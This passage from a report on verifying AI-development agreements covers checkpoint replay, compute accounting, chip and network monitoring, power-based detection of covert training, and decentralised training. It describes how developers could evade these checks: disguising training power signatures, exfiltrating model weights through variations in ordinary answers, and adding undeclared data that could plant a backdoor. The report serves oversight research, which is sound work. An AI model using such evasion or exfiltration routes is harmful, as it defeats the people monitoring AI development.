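Their other defence uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. The verifier tests each checkpoint on 1 per cent of the data that the developer supposedly used just before it. If the model shows no such advantage, the checkpoint is probably invented. These tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the original training, little enough that the verifier can check every segment. They detected a record that the experimenters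 had spliced together from two runs, and another in which they had made up intermediate checkpoints by averaging. The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with only 124 million parameters, but the effect was clearer in a model with a billion.

Data that the developer used but left out of the record is harder to detect, because the verifier cannot test whether a model has memorised documents that the verifier has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent undeclared computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment confirmed the discrepancy. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. Such an addition may be enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

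The fixed data order also fails for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own examples during training and the developer can't commit to them in advance. This has become a serious gap, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) require the developer to seal the complete record with a hash before a public source of random numbers determines which steps the verifier will repeat. Their prototype drew the random numbers locally. Each checkpoint must include the weights, the running averages that the training program uses to size its adjustments, the position in the data, and the state of the random number generator. With all of this saved, they repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and got exactly the same results.

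They also tried to save work by checking steps more often when their reported figures looked odd. They calculated how many checks would give a 90 per cent chance of including a false step, then timed audits of that size on an honest run. For two kinds of cheating that change the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each adjustment, the audit took 49 and 67 per cent less time than a purely random one. But skipped steps mostly looked normal, and in a case where all of them did, the audit took 38 per cent longer. Since the developer supplies the figures and can smooth them, a verifier facing a hostile state should probably keep most of its checks random.

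### How many segments to repeat

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This chance does not depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks work equally well for a run ten times as long. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to records of network traffic and finds that, if 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the false reporting.

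The formula is an approximation for runs with many segments. Xia and colleagues give the exact version for a run of N segments, of which k are false:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n segments out of N. The table applies this to a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B, divided into 10,000 segments, at the working rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100.

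| False segments out of 10,000 | Checks for a 95 per cent chance | Share of the run repeated | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.3 per cent | 3 days |
| 100 | About 300 | 3 per cent | 33 days |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 26 per cent | 9 months |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95 per cent | Nearly 3 years |

Random checks are therefore good at catching a developer that lied about much of a run, but they are likely to miss an alteration to a single segment. All the steps after the alteration can follow correctly from the altered weights, so repeating those later steps would not reveal it.

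Shorter segments take less compute to check but require more checkpoints. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights and running averages take up about 5 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints need about 50 petabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together, so that the verifier has to repeat only a small part of it.

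All these figures assume that the verifier recognises a false segment whenever it checks one. If it recognised only half of them, the chance of catching the developer in the first example with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

### Why exact repetition is hard

Two runs of the same training program on the same data usually end with slightly different weights, even if no one has tampered with either. Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits each long sum among thousands of small processors and combines the parts in an order that varies with the type of chip and the amount of work it handles at once. The differences build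 up over many training steps.

A verifier can accept results that are close enough. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the recorded and the repeated weights and compare it with how far the weights moved during the segment. *TAO* (2025) describes a finer method that sets a permitted error for each type of operation and narrows any dispute down to a single operation. Allowing some error lets the developer train at full speed on its usual software, but narrowing the tolerance to catch more deliberate changes also produces more false alarms against honest developers. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a malicious provider might exploit the tolerance to make changes that are too small to notice but still harmful, and that tolerance-based methods lack formal guarantees against this.

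The alternative is to train in a way that anyone can repeat exactly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, did this for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the data. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash at every step. Anyone can download a checkpoint, repeat a step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and compare every bit. On their cluster of 48 H100s, training was about five times slower than with standard software, and no frontier developer would accept that slowdown voluntarily.

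Exact repetition takes much less extra computing on the *same* type of chip. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), fixing the order of sums reduces the speed of matrix multiplication, which takes up most of training, by about 20 per cent. DeepSeek already uses software that makes training deterministic from end to end for its V4 model. An inspector with the right chips and DeepSeek's records could presumably repeat segments exactly, so the main obstacle would be getting permission.

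A verifier without the right chips might imitate them in software. *Hawkeye*, a program that reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, matched the chips' results bit for bit in tests on large matrices. But an expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real one. At that price, a verifier could settle a dispute about a few operations but could not repeat whole segments of the training run.

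### Do the declared jobs add up?

A perfect record of one training run does not show what else the cluster did. Compute accounting is meant to answer that question. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a register in which a data centre lists everything its chips did. The verifier checks a sample of the entries, partly by repeating them, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

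unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified jobs − verified idle time

For example, a cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. Its operator might declare 4.5 million for a training run, 1.6 million for serving customers, 0.6 million for experiments, and 0.3 million for repairs and idle time. The undeclared 0.2 million chip-hours would be enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at the working rate, which is below even the strictest proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP.

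The operator could still have exaggerated how long a genuine job took. If the training run needed only 3.6 million chip-hours, the other 0.9 million could have gone into an undeclared run of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The record of the declared run would be accurate in every other respect, and all its segments would pass. To catch this, the verifier needs to know how fast the job should have run. It can time the segments it repeats, but a small cluster doesn't reproduce the delays from 10,000 chips waiting for one another. Baker and colleagues list estimating the expected speed among the unsolved problems. Power measurements can separately indicate how heavily the chips were used.

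Training that anyone can repeat exactly may make it harder to account for how the chips were used. OPEN-1B's software used only about 5 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, so a verifier would want to be sure that nothing else was using the rest.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to reduce the accounting. The operator could arrange chips meant for inference in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text for customers, but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could then confirm the wiring and pay less attention to what those chips computed. They would need physical access, but not the operator's code.

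### Records from the chip

Shavit's scheme depends on firmware that the chip's owner cannot replace. Many chips already have secure boot, which is supposed to let them start only with software the manufacturer has approved. A chip can also hold a secret key and use it to sign its records. In principle, it could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model, which would give the verifier the most direct evidence available.

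The verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would have to rely on Huawei's chips, and a Chinese inspector in an American one on Nvidia's. In mid-2025, Baker and colleagues judged that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to withstand attacks by a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

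The H100 also counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding software faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. A government that wants to use such chips in 2032 would have to persuade the manufacturers to start now.

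### Records from the network

A network tap copies or hashes data as it passes along a cable. It works with existing chips, and its designers can put security ahead of speed. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most about a training run, but Baker and colleagues expect that manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to allow them.

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing the tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. A device there would hash everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would store the original data. If the verifier later challenged a hash, the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility and show that a declared job explained it.

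The design contains no processor that both sides have to trust, which makes it attractive for two governments that would never accept each other's chips. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let each side watch the other's equipment without interfering with it. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the hashes are genuine. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the result.

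Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months, with parts that cost less than the engineers' time. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no other connection leaves the building. Even then, an operator might hide information in small variations in a model's ordinary answers. They estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a very large data centre this way in under three days. The best defence is again exact repetition, because it removes the variation that could carry the information. The tap also can't detect a forbidden computation whose results stay inside the building.

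### Devices attached to the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a compromise between features inside the chip and taps outside it. A separate secure processor sits next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors all instructions and data passing in and out. The processor could save snapshots of the weights, count operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or limit which other chips it can connect to. In some versions, the enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tries to open it.

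Both sides have to trust this processor. The verifier needs to know that the owner cannot forge its records, and the owner needs to know that the processor won't leak secrets or shut down the data centre on a foreign government's orders. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could agree on a simple public design, supervise its manufacture, and take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

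In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the technology among those without working prototypes. No published work had measured how much it would slow the chip down. A tap at the edge of the data centre would reveal less, but it seems the better first project because it requires less trust and far fewer devices.

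### Protecting the developer's secrets

To repeat a segment of the training run, somebody must load the developer's weights, data and code onto a computer. These are among a company's most valuable secrets, and few developers would send them to a foreign inspectorate.

Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides secure, with no connection to the outside world. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the chips so that the developer cannot rig the test. To control what leaves the building, the developer watches the cables, supervises the operators, checks that they carry nothing out, and lets through only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". The hashes prove that the files brought into the building match those in the sealed record.

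Such a cluster would be small compared with the developer's own, but still large in absolute terms. As the table shows, checking 300 segments of a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B would occupy 1,000 H100s for a month. If the developer had trained on Huawei chips, the verifier would need some of those too, and might suspect them of containing a backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest also converting the developer's code to run on the verifier's own hardware and checking that the results roughly agree. They list building these clusters as work still to be done.

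Confidential computing could do a similar job without a special building. The chip encrypts the data in a protected area and gives access only to a program that both sides have approved. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a client could repeat blocks of a fine-tuning run inside such an area and check that the results match within a tolerance. Nvidia sells chips with this feature, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy tools. As with other chip security features, someone who breaks the protection may be able to give the verifier a false result or steal the developer's weights.

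Cryptographic proofs would require the least trust. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer shows mathematically that a computation had a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware or repeat any of the work. The difficulty is the cost of producing the proof:

- *zkDL* (2023) reported a proof in under a second for one training step, but for a network of only 10 million parameters.
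- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reported about 17 seconds for a step on 2,048 tokens, in a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights.
- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, needed 131 seconds to prove the main operations when a model of 13 billion parameters processes a text of 512 tokens. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

If proving time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, one machine taking 17 seconds per 2,048 tokens would need about a century for OPEN-1B's 400 billion. Many machines could share the work, but ordinary training changes all the weights and would take longer to prove per token than light fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues call proving a full training run impractical with current techniques, so their method proves test results instead. The developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor then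 chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. This could confirm a safety score for a model whose weights the auditor never sees, but it would not show which data or how much computation produced the model.

Treaty drafters seem to have expected faster progress on cryptographic proof of training. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four include it and only three include repeating declared jobs, although researchers can already repeat jobs at a useful scale.

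### How the check fails

A false record can pass if the lie is small or concerns reinforcement learning data that nobody could fix in advance. A record can also be accurate but incomplete, for example if a developer declares one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate. That rule does not suit fine-tuning, which legitimately starts from existing weights, often somebody else's. The verifier would also need the record of the run that produced those weights, which the developer may not have.

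If the hardware is compromised, the verifier may be comparing one false record with another. A manufacturer, perhaps on its government's orders, could approve firmware that skips the snapshots, or an owner could extract a chip's secret key and sign invented records. Physical inspection can reveal many attacks of this kind, because they usually damage the chip or its packaging. It is much less likely to reveal a flaw built into every chip at the factory, because inspectors would have no clean chip to compare it with.

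None of these methods can test a computation that left no record with the verifier. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that enforcement will fail first at hidden hardware. Some chips in known data centres would escape these checks too. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work that produces no weights to record, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell such work from training. The scheme would therefore exempt some chips from keeping snapshots, and inspectors could not tell from those chips what had been computed on them.

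## Detecting undeclared training from power use

A training run uses electricity even if the operator leaves it out of its records. In 2026 several researchers tested whether a verifier could recognise training from its power use. The method would help most at known data centres, where an operator might run an undeclared job on declared chips. It would not help find hidden sites.

### Why training has a rhythm

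A large training run divides each step among hundreds or thousands of chips. Each chip processes its share of the data, and then they all exchange results to update the weights together. As *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains, no chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished. The chips therefore compute and wait in unison. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power draw falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds when it switches from computing to communicating, and the whole site's draw rises and falls with that of its chips.

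Inference does not synchronize power use across groups of chips as training does. Requests arrive at random, and the software adds them to a chip's workload and removes them at every step. Groups of chips that serve different customers also fluctuate independently, so their swings in power use partly cancel. The combined swings of 100 independent groups are only about ten times as large as those of one group, compared with 100 times if the groups fluctuated in step.

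The power swings often repeat about once per second, but the rate varies. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion, in which data centre power swung about every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook the swings for a stability problem. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large training jobs on H100 systems, in which the time between swings ranged from one second to a few tens of seconds.

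These are real measurements, so there is little doubt that the rhythm exists and can reach the grid. It is much less certain that a verifier could detect it reliably, especially if the operator tried to hide it.

### A simulated meter on the site's supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to detect training using a meter on a data centre's main power supply. They tested it on simulated power use because companies keep measurements of whole sites secret. To simulate training, they adapted a model that Ko and Zhu had based on published measurements for *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They had to write their own model of inference, which they have not checked against real data.

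Each test compared two versions of the same data centre. A single large training run made up 90 per cent of the AI load in one version, and inference did in the other. Small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the remaining 10 per cent in both.

The detector takes five minutes of readings, cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. Training appears as a line that stands out from the background. The line tends to wander, because a single overheated or faulty chip can slow the whole job, so the detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving line. It compares all possible paths through the frames and gives the best one a score:

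V = (1/N) × max[ΣL − Σ|Δk|]

N is the number of frames. L measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the path's frequency stands out from the typical level in a frame. Δk is the size of the jump to the next frame, in steps of 1/16 Hz, so a path that jumps around scores badly. The detector raises an alarm if V is higher than in 99 per cent of the simulated inference cases.

At this 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the detector found every undisguised training run when the rhythm was fairly steady and 96 per cent when it wandered most. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 per cent of runs whose rhythm wandered moderately.

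The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection dropped to 32 per cent when readings were averaged over a full second, because this largely cancels a one-second cycle. The recorders that grid companies already use often report 30 or 60 times a second, which is more than enough.

The detector's limited frequency range is a bigger problem. It searched for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, a range that includes the rhythm Dominion recorded but not the slowest of the H100 jobs. A verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

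The detector was tested against eight ways of disguising training, at 46 settings in all. In 43 of these, it still caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows. The strongest disguise hid 73 per cent of the windows, but when results were combined over a whole day, the detector caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it. Watching for longer would not catch most of the other 13 per cent, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

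In small training experiments, the disguise took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality of model. That increase would extend a run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s from about 290 days to about 560. Another disguise took 267 per cent more computation, and the detector still detected every run within six hours. But the model in these experiments had only 30 million parameters, and tuning the training settings reduced the extra computation from 93 to 81 per cent. A large laboratory with a strong reason to hide might reduce it further.

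### Probes and counters at the chip

The measured evidence comes from individual chips and small groups of chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

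A chip working alone never pauses to exchange results with others, so the classifier could not rely on the regular pauses seen in a large run. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step. The speed of the chip's memory limits this update, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference doesn't change the weights, so it has no such dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. They wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so a new disguise might evade detection more often.

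In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from the counters built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and other figures. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest attempts to disguise training, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. When disguised training used several chips together, the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it. This is encouraging because frontier runs use thousands of chips, but the largest test used eight.

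But the operator's software reads these counters, so the operator could send the verifier invented figures or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-resistant counters, which do not yet exist.

All these classifiers learn to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current drawn by work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that differed. The recordings covered 23.4 hours on a single H200 running a small model. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, although it had no examples of either to learn from. In a separate day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

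This approach depends on a good reference recording. If the recording leaves out some declared work, the detector usually raises an alarm whenever that work runs, so the verifier soon notices. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the detector may learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run some training themselves to check that the detector still flags it. The recording should also cover more than one day, because detectors that relied on a single day's recording wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

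### How many false alarms

An error rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a verifier would apply the test over and over:

false alarms per day = sites × tests per site per day × false-alarm rate

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. If each window is tested with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, one honest site produces about three false alarms a day and 1,000 honest sites produce nearly 2,900, more than any inspectorate could follow up. A single daily test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about one false alarm a day across all 1,000 sites.

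If one of the 1,000 sites were training secretly with the strongest disguise, it would set off about 78 of its 288 five-minute tests each day, so fewer than 3 per cent of all alarms would be genuine. With the day-long test, nearly half of the alarms would be genuine.

Kimpson and colleagues built the day-long test by combining the five-minute scores. The running total starts at 1, and each window multiplies it by

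e = 1 / (2√p)

where p is roughly the share of simulated inference windows that scored at least as high. An average inference window has a p of 0.5 and multiplies the total by 0.7. A window that beats all 5,000 comparison windows multiplies it by 35. The alarm goes off at 1,000, so two such windows in a row are enough. If the windows are independent, an honest site has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the test runs. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, or 0.15 per cent.

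A single test left running for years could give even fewer false alarms, but it would become slower to detect training, because honest work keeps pushing the total down. After a month of honest work, even obvious training would need about 39 hours to set off the alarm, and disguised training far longer. Restarting the test every day avoids this delay but means accepting the one false alarm a day.

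Detection could be much less accurate at real sites than in the simulation. In a separate test of single workloads, Kimpson and colleagues tried five that were not training but whose power use rose and fell in a similar way, including inference requests sent at regular intervals. Three classifiers each marked at least 97 per cent of the recordings as training. An honest company that evaluates models in large batches might produce a similar pattern and set off the alarm every day. Inspectors could check the company's declared jobs once and keep a list of known causes, but a dishonest operator that knew the list could exploit it.

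Chip-level probes would produce more false alarms because there are so many chips. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 caused one false alarm a year, the verifier would get 27 a day. Nobody has shown that a detector can be even that reliable. Kimpson's test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for only 28 minutes. No false alarms occurred in those 28 minutes, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour.

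In Kimpson's study, an alarm meant only that the chip was doing something undeclared, and test programs unrelated to AI set it off as readily as training did. The site-level detector detects a training-like rhythm in power use but does not measure the size of the run, so if the rules permit training below a compute threshold, a permitted run may trigger the same alarm as a forbidden one.

### Why energy is a poor measure of computation

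To enforce a compute threshold, a verifier has to know how much computation took place. Total energy use could serve as a measure, since every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how well this measure works on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

Undeclared training is hard to detect from power use because the energy per operation varies. On the A100 it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on how many digits the chip kept for each number. Even when the verifier knew the number format, the energy per declared operation varied by a factor of two with the data. The verifier has to allow for the highest energy use. If the declared work uses less, the difference could power undeclared work without pushing the total above that allowance.

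The chip also needs free time for the undeclared work, so the maximum is the smaller of two limits:

β = min[ΔE / (r × C), γ(1 − h)]

β is the hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. ΔE is the energy that the verifier cannot attribute with certainty, r is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation, and C is the machine's capacity over the period. In the second limit, h is the share of capacity that the declared work occupies, and γ is how many times faster the chip can run the hidden work's number format.

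With a perfect meter and a known format for the declared work, β was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The true maximum may be lower, because the calculation combines several worst cases that might never occur together. But in a direct test, two jobs used the same total energy even though one performed extra operations worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so measuring energy alone could miss a great deal of hidden work.

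The table shows how knowing more would lower the limit. The last column applies the A100 results to 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, so it is only a rough illustration.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest possible hidden share | Time to hide 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 10 days |
| Also the chips' clock speed and the result of repeating the declared work | 0.34 | 34 days |
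| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as the language-model computation tested | 0.071 | 163 days |
| Also that the chips are never cold and idle | 0.059 | 196 days |

Repeating the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1. No external method of measuring clock speed is ready for use. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about what a cheating operator would do. Energy readings are therefore most useful for checking compute accounting and cannot replace it.

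### Getting a meter into the building

The outermost meter is the easiest to install, but new equipment may make it less useful. Sudden swings in demand can destabilise a power grid, so grid companies want data centres to smooth them out. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the American utility Southern Company limits a site's swings to 10 megawatts (MW) at frequencies that include the training rhythm. A 30 per cent swing at a 150 MW site would be 45 MW, well above that limit. *EasyRider* describes a power supply that turns sharp drops inside a rack into changes that take tens of seconds at the grid. Such smoothing could hide training at the outermost meter even if the operator had installed the equipment only to protect the grid.

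If batteries or special power supplies smooth the power draw, the verifier can place its meters between them and the chips. The number of meters depends on the site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data centre at Meta with 83,000 chips. It has 60 main switchboards, so 60 meters would cover it at that level. If the smoothing happened inside the racks, the verifier would have to meter about 2,300 racks instead. Meta also used smoothing software that removed the training pulses. Moving the meters would probably not recover the pulses, so inspectors would have to know what such software does.

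A field trial should use several real clusters with different power equipment and record power at the chips and at the external meters at the same time, to show how much of the signal survives. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers would need weeks of recordings from work known to contain no forbidden training, including large batches of inference. They should also test Huawei's chips, since every chip in these experiments came from Nvidia. A separate team would then try to train a useful model unnoticed, without telling the analysts when. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate was no higher than 0.1 per cent per day, the trial would need about 3,000 site-days without a false alarm, which would take ten sites ten months. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real multi-chip training but do not yet have the hardware.

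Even a proven method would require access to detailed power measurements. Satellite heat images can show that a building is warm, but not how its power use changes from second to second. Sensors elsewhere on the grid can detect a data centre suddenly disconnecting, but that is a far larger event than a training step. The local utility might have good enough records, but a government that refuses inspections is unlikely to hand them over. A regulator that controls only access to its market could ask a developer for its power logs, but the developer could edit them first.

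Under an agreement, inspectors could install and seal their own meter, and check that no generator or second cable also powered the chips. A government would probably accept a meter more readily than probes on the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered model designs and even weights from similar physical signals, but two readings a second for a whole building reveal far less. The two sides could reduce the risk further by having a sealed computer on site process the readings and send out only the day's result.

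## Dealing with training runs split across many sites

Inspections, satellite images and power meters each cover one site at a time. If a developer splits a training run among enough sites, each may look too small to matter. Splitting a run this way was hardly practical until a few years ago, and it is still very expensive for the largest models.

### Why large runs needed one site

The chips in a training run have to exchange results at every step, several times a second according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Cables inside a modern data centre carry 400 billion bits a second or more, while a home internet connection uploads about 60 million. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days over home connections. The model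 needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training it this way would take roughly 5,000 years.

Newer methods exchange results much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, allowed up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send by rounding the numbers or leaving out the smallest changes.

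The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work. In the experiments that Epoch AI reviews, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase cost as much again, a run on n sites would need more computation than a run at one site by a factor of

1.5^(log₈ n)

This comes to about 2.5 for 100 sites and 6 for 10,000. These figures are naive extrapolations, since the experiments used far fewer sites.

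### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind as of spring 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. In each round the participants computed for 20 minutes and exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, about 17 at a time. On several standard tests the model matches Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023.

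The table applies the formula C = 6ND to Covenant-72B and three other runs over the internet, including the one that *Agora* (2026) describes.

| Model | Participants | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 approved sites | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6 per cent |
| Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9 per cent |
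| Covenant-72B | Open, up to 20 at a time | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8 per cent |
| Pluralis-8B | Open, 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3 per cent |

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had taken about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest training runs over the internet. Covenant-72B, which followed in March 2026, did little to close the gap, and used only half the computation allowed under the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP. Pluralis-8B relied mainly on consumer chips and used about an eighteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

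### Who controls the sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" when a single operator uses several of its own sites, and "decentralised" when a community pools its hardware without a central coordinator.

Large companies already split training runs across their own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. A major reason is that few places can supply enough electricity for a very large run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, but Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The dozen sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, so they would be very hard to hide from satellites.

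The verifier could therefore easily find the sites, but it would have to add up the computation for the whole run rather than for each building. One company would hold the complete training record, and inspectors could repeat segments of the run as they would for a run at one site. If one site was in a country that refused inspections, inspectors could still repeat the segments trained there, but they could not confirm what else that site's chips had done.

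When participants pool their hardware, it is unclear who has to declare the run. Covenant-72B's organisers used a program that scored each contribution and decided which ones to include, and a public blockchain recorded the participants' identifiers. All exchanges went through one commercial storage company. A verifier could have learned a good deal from these sources, and a project that recruits strangers over the internet can hardly keep its existence secret. But organisers of such projects want to remove the remaining central control, which would leave regulators with nobody to order to stop a run. Kryś and colleagues found that no project had fully done so by mid-2025.

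A customer can also rent chips from several cloud companies and combine them in one run. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, a name that recalls splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Each company sees only a medium-sized job, and the companies are competitors that do not compare records.

### What it would cost to stay small

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a simulation to estimate the hardware cost of a training run that keeps every site below the strictest proposed registration limit, 16 H100-equivalents. The cost would be about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The first tenfold increase in computation multiplies the cost by about 19, and the second by about 124. The 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only about as good as one trained with a fifth as much computation at a single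 site.

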